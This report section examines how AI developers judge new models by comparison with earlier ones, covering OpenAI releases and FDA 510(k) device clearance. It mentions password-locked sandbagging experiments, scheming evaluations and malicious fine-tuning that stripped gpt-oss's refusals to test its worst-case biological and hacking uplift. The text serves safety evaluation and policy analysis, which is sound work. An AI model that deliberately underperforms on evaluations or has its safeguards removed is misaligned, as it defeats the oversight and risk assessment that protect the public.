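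*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) examines how companies might obey the letter of the EU's AI Act while defeating its purpose. A company could choose tests that make a model look less capable, which Yew and colleagues call "benchmark shopping", or make the model underperform on purpose. They cite experiments in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 and Claude to perform at chosen levels on a benchmark when a prompt contained a password, and they compare this with the devices that Volkswagen used to reduce its cars' emissions during tests.

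The researchers inferred these possibilities from the Act's wording and from how companies have behaved in other industries. They acknowledge that there was little evidence of companies doing this under the Act, which was still new. Companies also have a strong reason to advertise high scores. But a developer may publish its best results for customers and choose a less flattering comparison for its safety panel. If the panel's reasoning stayed private, outsiders would have no way of knowing.

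A vague word can undermine even an anchored comparison. Suppose a developer promises a new assessment when a model is "significantly" more capable than the last one it assessed in full, but gives no number. Its panel decides that a model 3.6 times ahead is not significantly more capable. The next model is 3.8 times ahead, which is hardly different, so the panel decides the same again. After several such decisions, even a model ten times ahead of the same comparison point may not seem significantly more capable.

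This is the original sorites paradox, since "significantly", like "heap", has no clear boundary. Some vagueness may be unavoidable because nobody has a reliable formula for how much more dangerous one model is than another. A precise number can also exclude a model that plainly deserves attention, while a vague word lets a cautious developer act early. Anthropic promised sabotage risk reports for all future frontier models "clearly exceeding" the capabilities of Claude Opus 4.5, and in February 2026 it published one for Claude Opus 4.6, although it could probably have argued that 4.6 did not clearly exceed 4.5.

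But the same word would have justified a less cautious decision. An outsider cannot show that a company broke a promise about "clearly" or "significantly" better models unless the improvement is enormous. A policy can reduce this problem by setting a numerical threshold and letting staff order an assessment below it. Anthropic's 2025 policy stated a margin and let its Responsible Scaling Officer order a full assessment of a model that had not reached it.

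### Whether small steps carry small risks

A developer might accept all of this and still see no danger in it. The developer could argue that the previous release has been available for months without causing a disaster and the new one is barely better, so the added risk must be tiny and assessing each small step would waste experts' time.

There is some evidence that capabilities improve gradually. Anthropic's first policy mentioned a safety buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale. In its October 2024 review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence. It considered the risk minimal "at present, where capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale", but warned that it might later need quantitative predictions.

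Gradual improvement makes a surprise between two neighbouring releases less likely, but it doesn't limit the total improvement across a series. If each release is reliably a little more capable than the last, the sixth will be much more capable than the model the developer assessed. A developer that skips an assessment because progress is smooth therefore has good reason to expect that it will eventually need a new one.

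A small step may also cross a danger threshold. Suppose the last fully assessed model scored 30% on a test of biological knowledge, and the developer decided beforehand that 65% would suggest the High level. If each release adds six points, the fifth scores 60% and the sixth scores 66%. The sixth step is no larger than the others, but the developer should now be calling in its experts and preparing safeguards, and it won't know that unless it has run the test.

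Equal multiples of effective compute may not mean equal increases in danger either. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* makes the related point that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks matters far more than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks kill so many more people. In the six-release series, the first step adds 0.9 times the original model's effective compute and the last adds 22.3 times. That doesn't make the last step 25 times as dangerous, because effective compute doesn't measure risk. But a developer can't show that a step is safe just by showing that an earlier step of the same multiple caused no harm.

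#### The same mistake in comparisons of risk

A similar process can occur when companies judge marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. If companies use the second kind, each model may look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* uses the term "risk creep" for many small increases that compound although none crosses a threshold by itself.

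Open-weight models are a particularly clear case because a developer cannot withdraw them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes basing each open-weight release on a comparison with the previous one as a "slippery slope". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines may let total risk rise undetected across the industry.

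The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, counters that a fixed baseline could put a careful company at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. This is a serious argument about when a company should hold a model back. It is a much weaker argument against requiring the company to find out what the model can do, because a company that learns its model is dangerous can still decide how to respond to its competitors.

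Williams and colleagues use an analogy to explain why "my contribution was small" is a poor defence. A miner develops a fatal cancer after working in five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the miner would have become ill without exposure at their mine. Courts in some countries would still hold every owner liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for an illness that the mines caused together. The case for responsibility is simpler for a series of releases, since one developer may have made them all.

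#### Testing the objection

The test in a particular case is whether the last full assessment still describes the current model. This compares the current model directly with the last one fully assessed, so the number of releases between them and the size of each step don't matter.

Sometimes the answer will be yes, and then the objection is right. In the biology example, the first release scores 36%, compared with 30% for the assessed model and 65% for the warning level. If the other tests show similar results and the developer offers the model in the same way, the old report is still a fair guide, and the experts would probably learn little from a second full assessment. By the fifth release, at 60%, the old report would mislead anyone who relied on it, because it describes a model far from the warning level and the current model has almost reached it. This is true even though the fifth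 release scores only six points higher than the fourth.

The developer needs some evidence to answer the question, but not a full assessment each time. It can repeat the automated tests from the last report and compare the results. The old report no longer applies if a score is much closer to a warning level or if the new model can do something the old tests did not measure.

The result of an assessment can change even if the model stays the same. In a full assessment under its 2025 policy, Anthropic asked whether a model was unlikely to reach a danger threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". The conclusion therefore depended partly on a forecast of what other people would learn to do with the model. If they discover a much better way to get results from it, the assessment may no longer be accurate, so the policy provided for preliminary assessments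 of existing models as well as new ones.

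## Releases judged by comparison: GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss

### GPT-4.5: the largest model, but not a frontier one

On February 27, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest language model to date. OpenAI (2025) wrote in the system card that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model", explaining that it had no new frontier capabilities compared with the company's reasoning models. GPT-4.5 also scored lower on most of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tests than o1, o3-mini and deep research, a web research agent.

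This surprised people who had taken "frontier" to mean the biggest models. *GPT-4.5*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, gave an outsider's estimate that the model used roughly ten times as much training compute as GPT-4. It concluded that GPT-4.5 was a frontier model but that its release was not very exciting.

A larger model was no longer always more capable, because OpenAI was now improving its models in two ways. GPT-4.5 scaled up pre-training, which mainly gives a model broader knowledge, while o1 and its relatives had learned to reason through problems at length. On PersonQA, a test of facts about people, GPT-4.5 answered 78% of questions correctly, against 55% for o1 and 28% for GPT-4o. But it solved only 2% of professional-level hacking challenges, even with twelve attempts at each. *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) cites two former employees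 who said OpenAI had originally meant the model to be GPT-5, but it never showed the general leap in performance the name would have implied.

Whether GPT-4.5 was a frontier model therefore depended on how its capabilities were measured. OpenAI used its tests of dangerous capabilities, which makes sense for a safety duty. A model does not need stricter safeguards just because it knows more than o1 about people's biographies.

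The label also had little practical effect, because OpenAI assessed the model anyway. It ran automated tests throughout training and on the finished model. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to an earlier version for seven days and estimated that it could complete tasks of about 30 minutes with 50% reliability. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-4.5 scored lower on scheming than o1 but higher than GPT-4o. The Safety Advisory Group rated the model medium risk overall, partly because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Medium was the highest rating at which the company then allowed a release, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* web page.

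OpenAI could say that GPT-4.5 trailed its reasoning models because it had tested all of them. A developer that skips the tests by labeling its model "not frontier" lacks that evidence.

OpenAI deleted the sentence about GPT-4.5 within hours, for reasons Kahn could not establish. In April, when it announced the updated Preparedness Framework, the company listed GPT-4.5 among the examples of how it publishes findings "with each frontier model release", though the model had not become more capable since February. Perhaps OpenAI was using the phrase loosely to mean any major launch, since the list also included the agents Operator and deep research. But anyone checking whether the promise covered a model like GPT-4.5 would have concluded that it didn't in February and that it did seven weeks later.

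### GPT-4.1 and the stronger-sibling defence

OpenAI's labeling more clearly affected what the public learned about GPT-4.1, which it released in April 2025. The company said the model was not a frontier model and published no system card for it. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news outlet, pointed out that OpenAI had published safety reports for its earlier fine-tuned models.

eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* reports that in OpenAI's internal testing, GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o by 21.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering tasks. OpenAI gave customers this evidence that the model was much better than its predecessor, but did not publish a safety report on GPT-4.1.

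The best defence of this decision is that OpenAI had already assessed stronger models, and if those were safe to release, a weaker one should be too. It had published system cards for o1, o3-mini and deep research, and it also published one for o3. *OpenAI Launches Cost-Effective Alternatives*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes o3 and GPT-4.1 as part of the same refresh of OpenAI's range.

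For the most severe harms, this is a good argument. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. If GPT-4.1 was weaker than those models in every dangerous field, it could not pose such risks either, even if someone easily got around its refusals. But GPT-4.1 would have to be weaker in every one of those fields, and a large gain in coding is a reason to check its hacking ability in particular. OpenAI may have checked, but it published no results that would let outsiders confirm it.

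The defence is much weaker for the other things that system cards cover, such as how reliably a model refuses harmful requests, because a less capable model is not necessarily better behaved. The GPT-4.5 card includes a test called StrongReject, which scores how safely a model responds to the most effective known tricks for getting around its refusals. GPT-4.5 scored 0.34 and o1 scored 0.87, although o1 was the more capable model on most dangerous-capability tests. On another set of prompts, which asked for risky advice such as help with planning attacks, GPT-4.5 gave safe answers 46% of the time, compared with 68% for o1. However, GPT-4.5 did slightly better than o1 on tricks written by human testers.

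SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, found a similar problem with GPT-4.1 in independent tests. According to CyberScoop, SplxAI found the model three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse. SplxAI has a commercial interest in showing that models need testing, and its figure measures how often misuse gets through, not how much harm could follow. Even so, a reader would look for this kind of result in a system card. Assessments of o1 or o3 could not have revealed the problem, because it came from how OpenAI trained GPT-4.1.

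The argument about severe harm worked in April 2025 because, by OpenAI's standard, even the strongest model in the range was not capable of severe harm without safeguards. The argument became weaker that August, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and treated it as High in biology. Since then, a model slightly weaker than the flagship might also be dangerous, and its safety may depend on its safeguards, which can differ between two models in the same range.

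### Incremental releases since GPT-4.1

OpenAI handled a later incremental release better. Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) describes the two models as the next iteration of GPT-5. OpenAI continued to treat them as High in biology and kept the same safeguards. It tested near-final versions for cybersecurity and AI self-improvement and concluded that, like their predecessors, they had no plausible chance of reaching the High level.

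The addendum also reports that GPT-5.1 Thinking was slightly worse than its predecessor at avoiding harassment, hateful language and forbidden sexual content, and worse at handling prompts about self-harm that included images. A document this short cannot have taken the company much work, and a similar one for GPT-4.1 would have answered much of the criticism of that release.

However, OpenAI gave only its conclusion about dangerous capabilities, without any scores. A reader cannot tell whether GPT-5.1 was far below the High level in cybersecurity or just below it, or whether it was closer than GPT-5 had been. The company could repeat the same sentence for several releases while the distance shrank. That distance disappeared within ten months of the addendum, when OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

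On March 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and a more expensive version, GPT-5.4 Pro, with a system card that covered only Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means state of the art), Mahajan and a co-author (2026) argued that Pro was probably the best system in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, such as biological research. They could not find any public safety results for it.

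They found the problem by accident. While testing another model, they ran a biology benchmark on the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, spent $6,000 on computing, and noticed that Pro did considerably better. They looked for OpenAI's own figures to compare and found no system card for that version either. They estimate that GPT-5.2 Pro was the leading model for some biological tasks for about two months.

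OpenAI had not called these versions non-frontier. Where it explained its reasoning, it said that Pro is the same model used differently. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI describes the Pro version as GPT-5 Thinking with a setting that uses more computing power in parallel when answering. It considered its safety results for the ordinary version "strong proxies" for Pro and did not repeat the tests. Earlier, it had referred readers to the o3 card for safety information about o3-pro. After a commenter pointed this out, Mahajan and the co-author corrected their post, acknowledging that Pro was probably not a separate model and that others had raised the issue before.

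Running the same model many times can raise the chance of solving a problem. If a model solves a problem in 20% of attempts, a system that makes eight independent attempts and always recognises a correct one has a 1 − 0.8^8, or about 83%, chance of solving it. Real systems do worse because they sometimes pick a wrong answer and because attempts by the same model tend to fail in the same ways. But an attacker can use whatever the whole system produces, and OpenAI's framework calls for tests at the strongest settings.

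When OpenAI assessed GPT-5, it also ran its biological tests on the Pro version, because the ordinary version was already near the High level in biology and parallel computing could raise some scores further. It is reasonable that developers should rely less on results from a related model as a model gets closer to a danger threshold. The public does not know whether OpenAI applied this rule to GPT-5.4 Pro.

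Mahajan and the co-author thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's filters for dangerous requests also protect its closed models. They objected to the precedent and the missing information. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had similarly argued that if the company skipped a full assessment of o3-pro because the results would barely differ, it should say so. Outsiders could then at least check the reason.

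### gpt-oss: testing the worst case

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model as open-weight models. It ran an unusually demanding assessment and used comparisons to interpret the results, not to avoid testing.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) considers whether someone could fine-tune the larger model to reach the High level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. The first question uses a fixed standard of danger, but the answer to the second depends on what other companies have already released.

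In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the part of an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They called their method malicious fine-tuning.

They first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests, which reduced its refusals to nearly zero without making it less capable. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 challenges from hacking competitions and blocked websites that contained the solutions.

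They compared the result with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the High level. In biology, they also compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open models by Chinese companies.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against rivals' open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how for making biological threats | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
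| Written answers on the stages of making a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside tests by SecureBio, on average | About equal | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated attacks on computer networks | Both scored 0% without hints | Not compared |

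The Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High level even after this training. OpenAI also found that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level on most biological tests. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available but would not significantly advance the frontier.

The malicious training helped much more in biology than in hacking. The biological gains came mostly from removing refusals and adding the browser. Neither mattered much in hacking, where the model had never refused and rarely chose to browse. Its hacking failures mostly came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches. A later open model with better general skills might therefore be better at hacking without any special training.

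The researchers also tried taking the most common of several answers, or letting the model choose the best of several possible next steps, but neither improved it much. Extra computing power at the time of answering may improve OpenAI's Pro versions, but used in these ways it did little for gpt-oss. An attacker could also repeat an attack until it works. By extrapolating from their results, Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on someone else's network probably could not.

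The study gives a lower bound on the worst case, as the researchers acknowledge. Their hacking data contained no real, previously unknown software flaws, and they gave the model only basic tools. OpenAI had also removed some dangerous biological material from the model's original training data, and the researchers did not test whether an attacker could restore that knowledge through further pre-training.

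#### What the comparison with rivals can show

Wallace and colleagues applied malicious fine-tuning only to gpt-oss, not to the rivals' models. They note that this understates how dangerous the rivals' models could become, so gpt-oss probably added even less than the scores suggest. But the study therefore did not establish how dangerous the rivals' models could become. If one of them could have reached the High level after the same fine-tuning, gpt-oss would still have looked like a small addition.

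The finding that some open model was already "at or near" gpt-oss on most tests also combines results from different models. The nearest rival was Kimi K2 on one test and DeepSeek on another. A group of rivals can match a new model on every test even if none of them matches it overall. Comparing the new model with the group is fair for an attacker who can switch between models for different parts of a task, but it overstates what was already available to an attacker who needs a single model that is good at everything.

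Wallace and colleagues gave more weight to differences from existing technology than OpenAI had for earlier releases, because a developer can do little about an open-weight model after releasing it. The same fact could support the opposite conclusion, because if nobody can correct a mistake, the model's total danger seems at least as important as how much danger it adds.

### How marginal risk can grow across an industry

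OpenAI's second question about gpt-oss is an example of marginal-risk reasoning, which can increase the total danger when several companies use it in turn. Suppose the best open model scores 45 on a test of biological skill, the High level starts at 65, and everyone considers a lead of five points or less a small addition. One company releases a model that scores 50, and three others follow with models that score 55, 60 and 65. Each can truthfully call its own contribution small, but anyone can now download a model at the High level. Nobody can withdraw the earlier models, so the baseline only rises. A fixed rule against releasing open models that score above 60 would have stopped the last release, regardless of what the other companies had done.

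Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open-weight releases could push the frontier to the High or Critical level without any single large step, and recommended considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk. OpenAI considered absolute risk for gpt-oss by asking whether the model could reach the High level. If the answer had been yes, the company would have had to decide how much weight to give to the similar models already available.

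#### OpenAI's limits on the argument

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its requirements if a rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause does cover Critical models, but Fortune's summary leaves out most of its conditions.

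OpenAI must meet conditions on overall risk, public notice and stronger protection than the rival's. It must also "rigorously confirm" that the rival has created the situation, so a rumour about a forthcoming model is not enough. It promises to share information to support its claim that it is more protective than the rival.

These conditions prevent OpenAI from simply copying a careless competitor, but they still let the least careful company determine how far the others may lower their safeguards. If a rival released a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, several companies with the same clause could each reduce theirs to just above that level. The main obstacle would be the condition about overall risk, which sets no numerical limit. Each reduction might look too small to matter next to the risk the rival had already created.

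OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers other companies' models in its ordinary decisions. When it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, one factor is the risk from other companies' deployed models that have reached the danger thresholds. The framework does not apply the clause's conditions to this judgement, so the group could accept somewhat weaker safeguards because of a rival's model without formally making an adjustment that the company would have to announce.

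#### Anthropic's limits

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, took effect in July 2026. It does not forbid marginal-risk arguments, but for every threat in a Risk Report it requires Anthropic to analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the company's contribution to the total risk is limited.

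If Anthropic concludes that the risk from the whole industry is high and justifies going ahead partly on marginal grounds, it must also explain how its models and protections compare with those of competitors, how much the comparison influenced its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal argument plays a major role in the decision, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could otherwise approve by themselves.

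These rules make it harder to use the argument quietly. An outsider can read the absolute assessment next to the marginal one and see whether total risk has risen from one report to the next. However, unlike OpenAI, Anthropic sets no minimum level of safeguards relative to a rival, and the company decides whether the argument played a "major role". The extra approval also comes from within Anthropic's governance, although the trust has no reason to hurry a product to market.

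Anthropic also uses comparison to raise its standards. It promises to match or exceed the precautions of competitors whose models are above its policy's threshold for automating AI research, and to delay its own development until it does. This commitment depends on Anthropic having strong evidence that every one of these competitors can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, so it doesn't apply if even one of them is careless.

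## Approval by comparison in medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets companies sell most of the new medical devices it reviews because they resemble devices already on sale. Congress set up this system in 1976, so decades of records show what happens when each product is judged against an earlier one.

The main FDA route to market for medical devices is called 510(k), after a section of the law. The manufacturer names a legally marketed device, known as the predicate, and must show that its own device is "substantially equivalent" to it. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* explains this as at least as safe and effective as the predicate. The two devices must also have the same intended use. The FDA rarely asks for clinical evidence about the new device, though it requires such evidence in premarket approval, a stricter route for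 high-risk devices. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA to modernize medical device approval process* (2018), the FDA cleared 3,173 devices through 510(k) in 2017, or 82% of all the devices it cleared or approved that year.

A predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older predicate, so the point of comparison shifts over time, and a chain of predicates can run for decades.

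### How far the chains reach

Many chains of equivalence claims begin with a device that nobody had to prove safe. Before 1976, US device regulation covered little more than misleading labels and hygienic manufacturing. Congress then sorted devices into three classes by risk and let new devices claim equivalence to those already on sale. It intended high-risk devices to go through premarket approval, but let them use the easier 510(k) route until the FDA had written the necessary rules. At the end of 2012, 19 types of high-risk device were still using 510(k), including metal-on-metal hip implants.

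The FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant, in July 2008 without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) uses FDA documents to trace the implant's ancestry back more than five decades through 95 devices, including 52 different hip-socket components. Manufacturers could also claim equivalence to parts of earlier devices, so a new combination of parts could be cleared even if nobody had used them together.

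Two months after the clearance, Australia's joint registry reported that surgeons were redoing ASR XL operations unusually often. By 2010 the registry for England and Wales put the five-year rate of repeat surgery at about 13%, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that year. Ardaugh and colleagues argued that a clinical trial might have revealed the problem, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The problem had become evident in the Australian data after nine months.

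This case cannot show how common such failures are, because the researchers chose an implant they already knew had failed. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) avoids this problem by covering every surgical mesh that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. Surgical mesh is a sheet of material that surgeons implant to support weakened tissue. For each of the 77 meshes, Zargar and Carr looked up the predicates the manufacturer had named, then the predicates of those predicates, until the records ran out.

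A typical mesh cited only one predicate, and these predicates had reached the market an average of 4.5 years earlier. But the median mesh had 33 ancestors, spread over about seven generations. Of the 400 predecessors that Zargar and Carr found, 97% descended from six meshes that were on sale before 1976. Small steps added up to a long distance, as in the invented series of six AI releases.

Faults can spread along such a chain before anyone notices them. Three of the 400 predecessors were later recalled for design or material flaws that had caused serious, irreversible harm. By then they had been on the market for three to five years, and other meshes already relied on them. Of the 74 recent meshes with usable records, 12 (16%) descended from at least one of the three.

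A mesh descended from a defective device does not necessarily share the defect, since its manufacturer may have copied a sound feature and left out the faulty one. Zargar and Carr acknowledge that it is hard to measure how often flaws pass from one device to the next. But the rules did little to prevent this. According to UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013), a device that its maker had voluntarily recalled could still serve as a predicate unless the FDA had ordered its removal or a court had found that the maker had misrepresented it.

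### Recalled and very old predicates

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that had Class I recalls, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. It identified predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those (44.1%) had used a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Devices with such predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a later Class I recall as matched devices without them, with a wide uncertainty range of 3.6 to 11.4 times.

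The 44.1% figure describes devices that had already had serious problems, not cleared devices in general. *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023) examined 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared from 2003 to 2018, and 93.9% of these cited no predicate with an ongoing recall. The 0.8% that cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were about nine percentage points more likely to be recalled. Neither study shows that the predicate caused the later recall, because complicated devices tend to have complicated predicates, and both may be more likely to fail.

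Scott Gottlieb, then the FDA's commissioner, said in 2018 that nearly 20% of 510(k) clearances relied on a predicate more than ten years old. He did not think this made the products unsafe, but worried that some devices were not improving (AHA, 2018). The study of 35,176 devices gives some support to his view on safety, because devices whose newest predicate was older had slightly fewer recalls. One possible reason is that ten years on sale is enough time for a device's faults to be found. If so, the quality of the evidence about the comparison point matters more than the comparison point's age.

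### The case for the 510(k) route

Most cleared devices are never recalled. In the large study, 11.4% had a Class I recall or a less serious Class II recall by the end of 2020. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric et al., 2026) found a recall rate of 6.2% among 3,194 devices, only 11 of which had a Class I recall.

Premarket approval does not guarantee safety either. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, found that 97% of recalled devices had come through 510(k), but that an approved device had 2.7 times the hazard of recall of a cleared one, and 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall. This is probably because the FDA reserves premarket approval for devices that are dangerous when they fail. Raw recall rates therefore cannot show which route catches faults better.

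Figures in *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a systematic review, suggest that approval by comparison is most worrying for high-risk devices. From 2003 to 2007, the FDA cleared about 11,900 lower-risk devices and 228 high-risk devices through 510(k). High-risk devices made up about 2% of these clearances, but 13 (16%) of the 80 most serious recalls of cleared devices between 2005 and 2009. The periods do not match exactly, and high-risk devices would have more serious recalls under any system. Still, Congress had wanted the FDA to assess these devices on their own merits.

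In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advised the US government on health, concluded that a route based on equivalence could not establish that devices were safe and effective, and recommended replacing it. The FDA and the device industry disagreed, and in 2018 the agency's leaders still said they believed "firmly in the merits" of the route. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* describes a continuing dispute over whether reliance on predicates is unsound for every device or only for risky and complex ones. The recall figures fit the second view better.

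The FDA also has to decide quickly. MedTech Dive reports that the agency agreed to cut the total time to a 510(k) decision from 128 days in 2023 to 112 in 2027. Full clinical trials for thousands of devices a year would take far longer, and many of those devices differ little from products doctors already understand.

### What the FDA has changed

The FDA has mostly kept the comparison and added alternatives to it. After Gottlieb's 2018 announcement, it created an optional route in which a manufacturer can show that its device meets recognised performance standards instead of testing it directly against a predicate (Citeline, *Standards, Not Predicates Emphasized In Finalized Alternative 510(k) Pathway*). This works like a fixed threshold, but only for manufacturers that choose it. The FDA went further with mesh used to repair pelvic organ prolapse, moving it into the high-risk class, so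 manufacturers had to apply for premarket approval.

In 2023 the FDA published draft advice, *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device*, which recommends, among other things, avoiding predicates with design-related recalls. This would address the problem in the mesh study, but the advice is not binding, and the FDA explained in a webinar that the drafts would not alter the legal standard for equivalence. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still listed the advice as "under construction".

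### The rule for changing a cleared device

The FDA uses a different comparison when a manufacturer modifies a device it already sells. The manufacturer needs a new clearance if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or is a major change in the intended use. This includes improvements, so a company that redesigns a device to make it much safer should usually submit it again.

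FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) tells manufacturers to compare the modified device with the version in their most recent clearance, not the version now on sale. They may make many small changes without a new submission, but they must repeat this anchored comparison each time and should submit once the cumulative effect is large enough. For example, if a manufacturer makes an implant 2% thinner every year, and a 5% reduction could significantly affect its strength, it has to submit the implant after the third change.

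Other parts of the guidance make the rule harder to evade. A manufacturer that decides against a new submission should confirm the decision with its routine tests, and reconsider if the results are unexpected. It must document the change and show the records to an FDA investigator on request. The guidance is not binding, although the regulation behind it is. A separate document covers software changes. The manufacturer makes the initial judgement itself, so the word "significantly" leaves it some discretion, as it does for an AI developer.

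A more basic limit of the rule is that the review it triggers is itself a comparison. When the manufacturer submits its modified device, the FDA again asks whether it is substantially equivalent to a predicate. If the FDA clears it, that version becomes the reference for later changes. The device can therefore continue to drift even if an anchored trigger brings every large change to the regulator's attention. A trigger based on the last full assessment works only if that assessment measured how dangerous the product was.

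### Approving changes in advance

This rule is a problem for AI software in medical devices, because its makers may want to retrain it often. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review planned updates in advance, together with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they could create.

For example, a company that sells software for reading chest scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan would specify the tests for each retrained version and the minimum accuracy it must reach. A version that met these conditions could go on sale without another submission, while an update outside the plan could need one. Small updates cannot gradually stretch the limits, because the limits come from the plan and not from the latest version.

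The FDA issued guidance on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for AI software in December 2024, followed by *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025) in August 2025. The plans are available under premarket approval as well as 510(k) (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). An international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for adopting them, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

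An AI developer could do something similar for routine updates to a general-purpose model, by deciding during a full assessment which later changes the assessment will cover. This would work for a quantized version or a minor fine-tune, but poorly for a new generation of models, because nobody can list in advance all the abilities that a large training run will produce.

### How far the analogy with AI models goes

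Under the September 2023 White House wording, a new AI model could be compared with one that nobody had assessed. The six old meshes posed the same problem, because they became the basis for hundreds of others without having to meet any standard of safety and effectiveness.

The device system is stricter about review and disclosure. The FDA examines a submission for every device that needs clearance, and manufacturers normally name their predicates in public. A developer that decides its model is not "frontier" may publish nothing, not even which model it used for comparison. Zargar and Carr reconstructed most of a device family tree from public records, although information was missing in 128 cases. Nobody outside the AI companies could do the same for their releases.

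Devices also build up long records of use, since surgeons may implant the same hip for years and registries can record how many fail. An AI model may have a successor before anyone has learned much from its use. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.1 three months after GPT-5. A bad hip injures patients one at a time, so regulators can notice injuries increasing, whereas a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might cause no visible harm until the first catastrophe. Several months without visible harm are therefore much weaker evidence of safety for such a model than for an implant.

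AI developers, however, can repeat automated tests on each new version far faster than a device maker can learn how an implant wears, so comparing every version with an older one is relatively easy. They can also switch off a model that runs only on their own servers, while a patient with a faulty implant may need surgery. If they release a model's weights, they can neither switch off nor remove the copies other people hold.

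The largest difference between medical devices and general-purpose AI models is that a device has an intended use. The FDA can ask whether two hip implants do the same job equally well, and it can treat a new purpose as a reason for a new review. A general-purpose model has no such defined use, and its most dangerous use may be one its developer never intended. Device regulators now face a similar problem. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to devices that use generative AI. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027 include drafting guidance on these devices.

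## Comparing with the last fully assessed model

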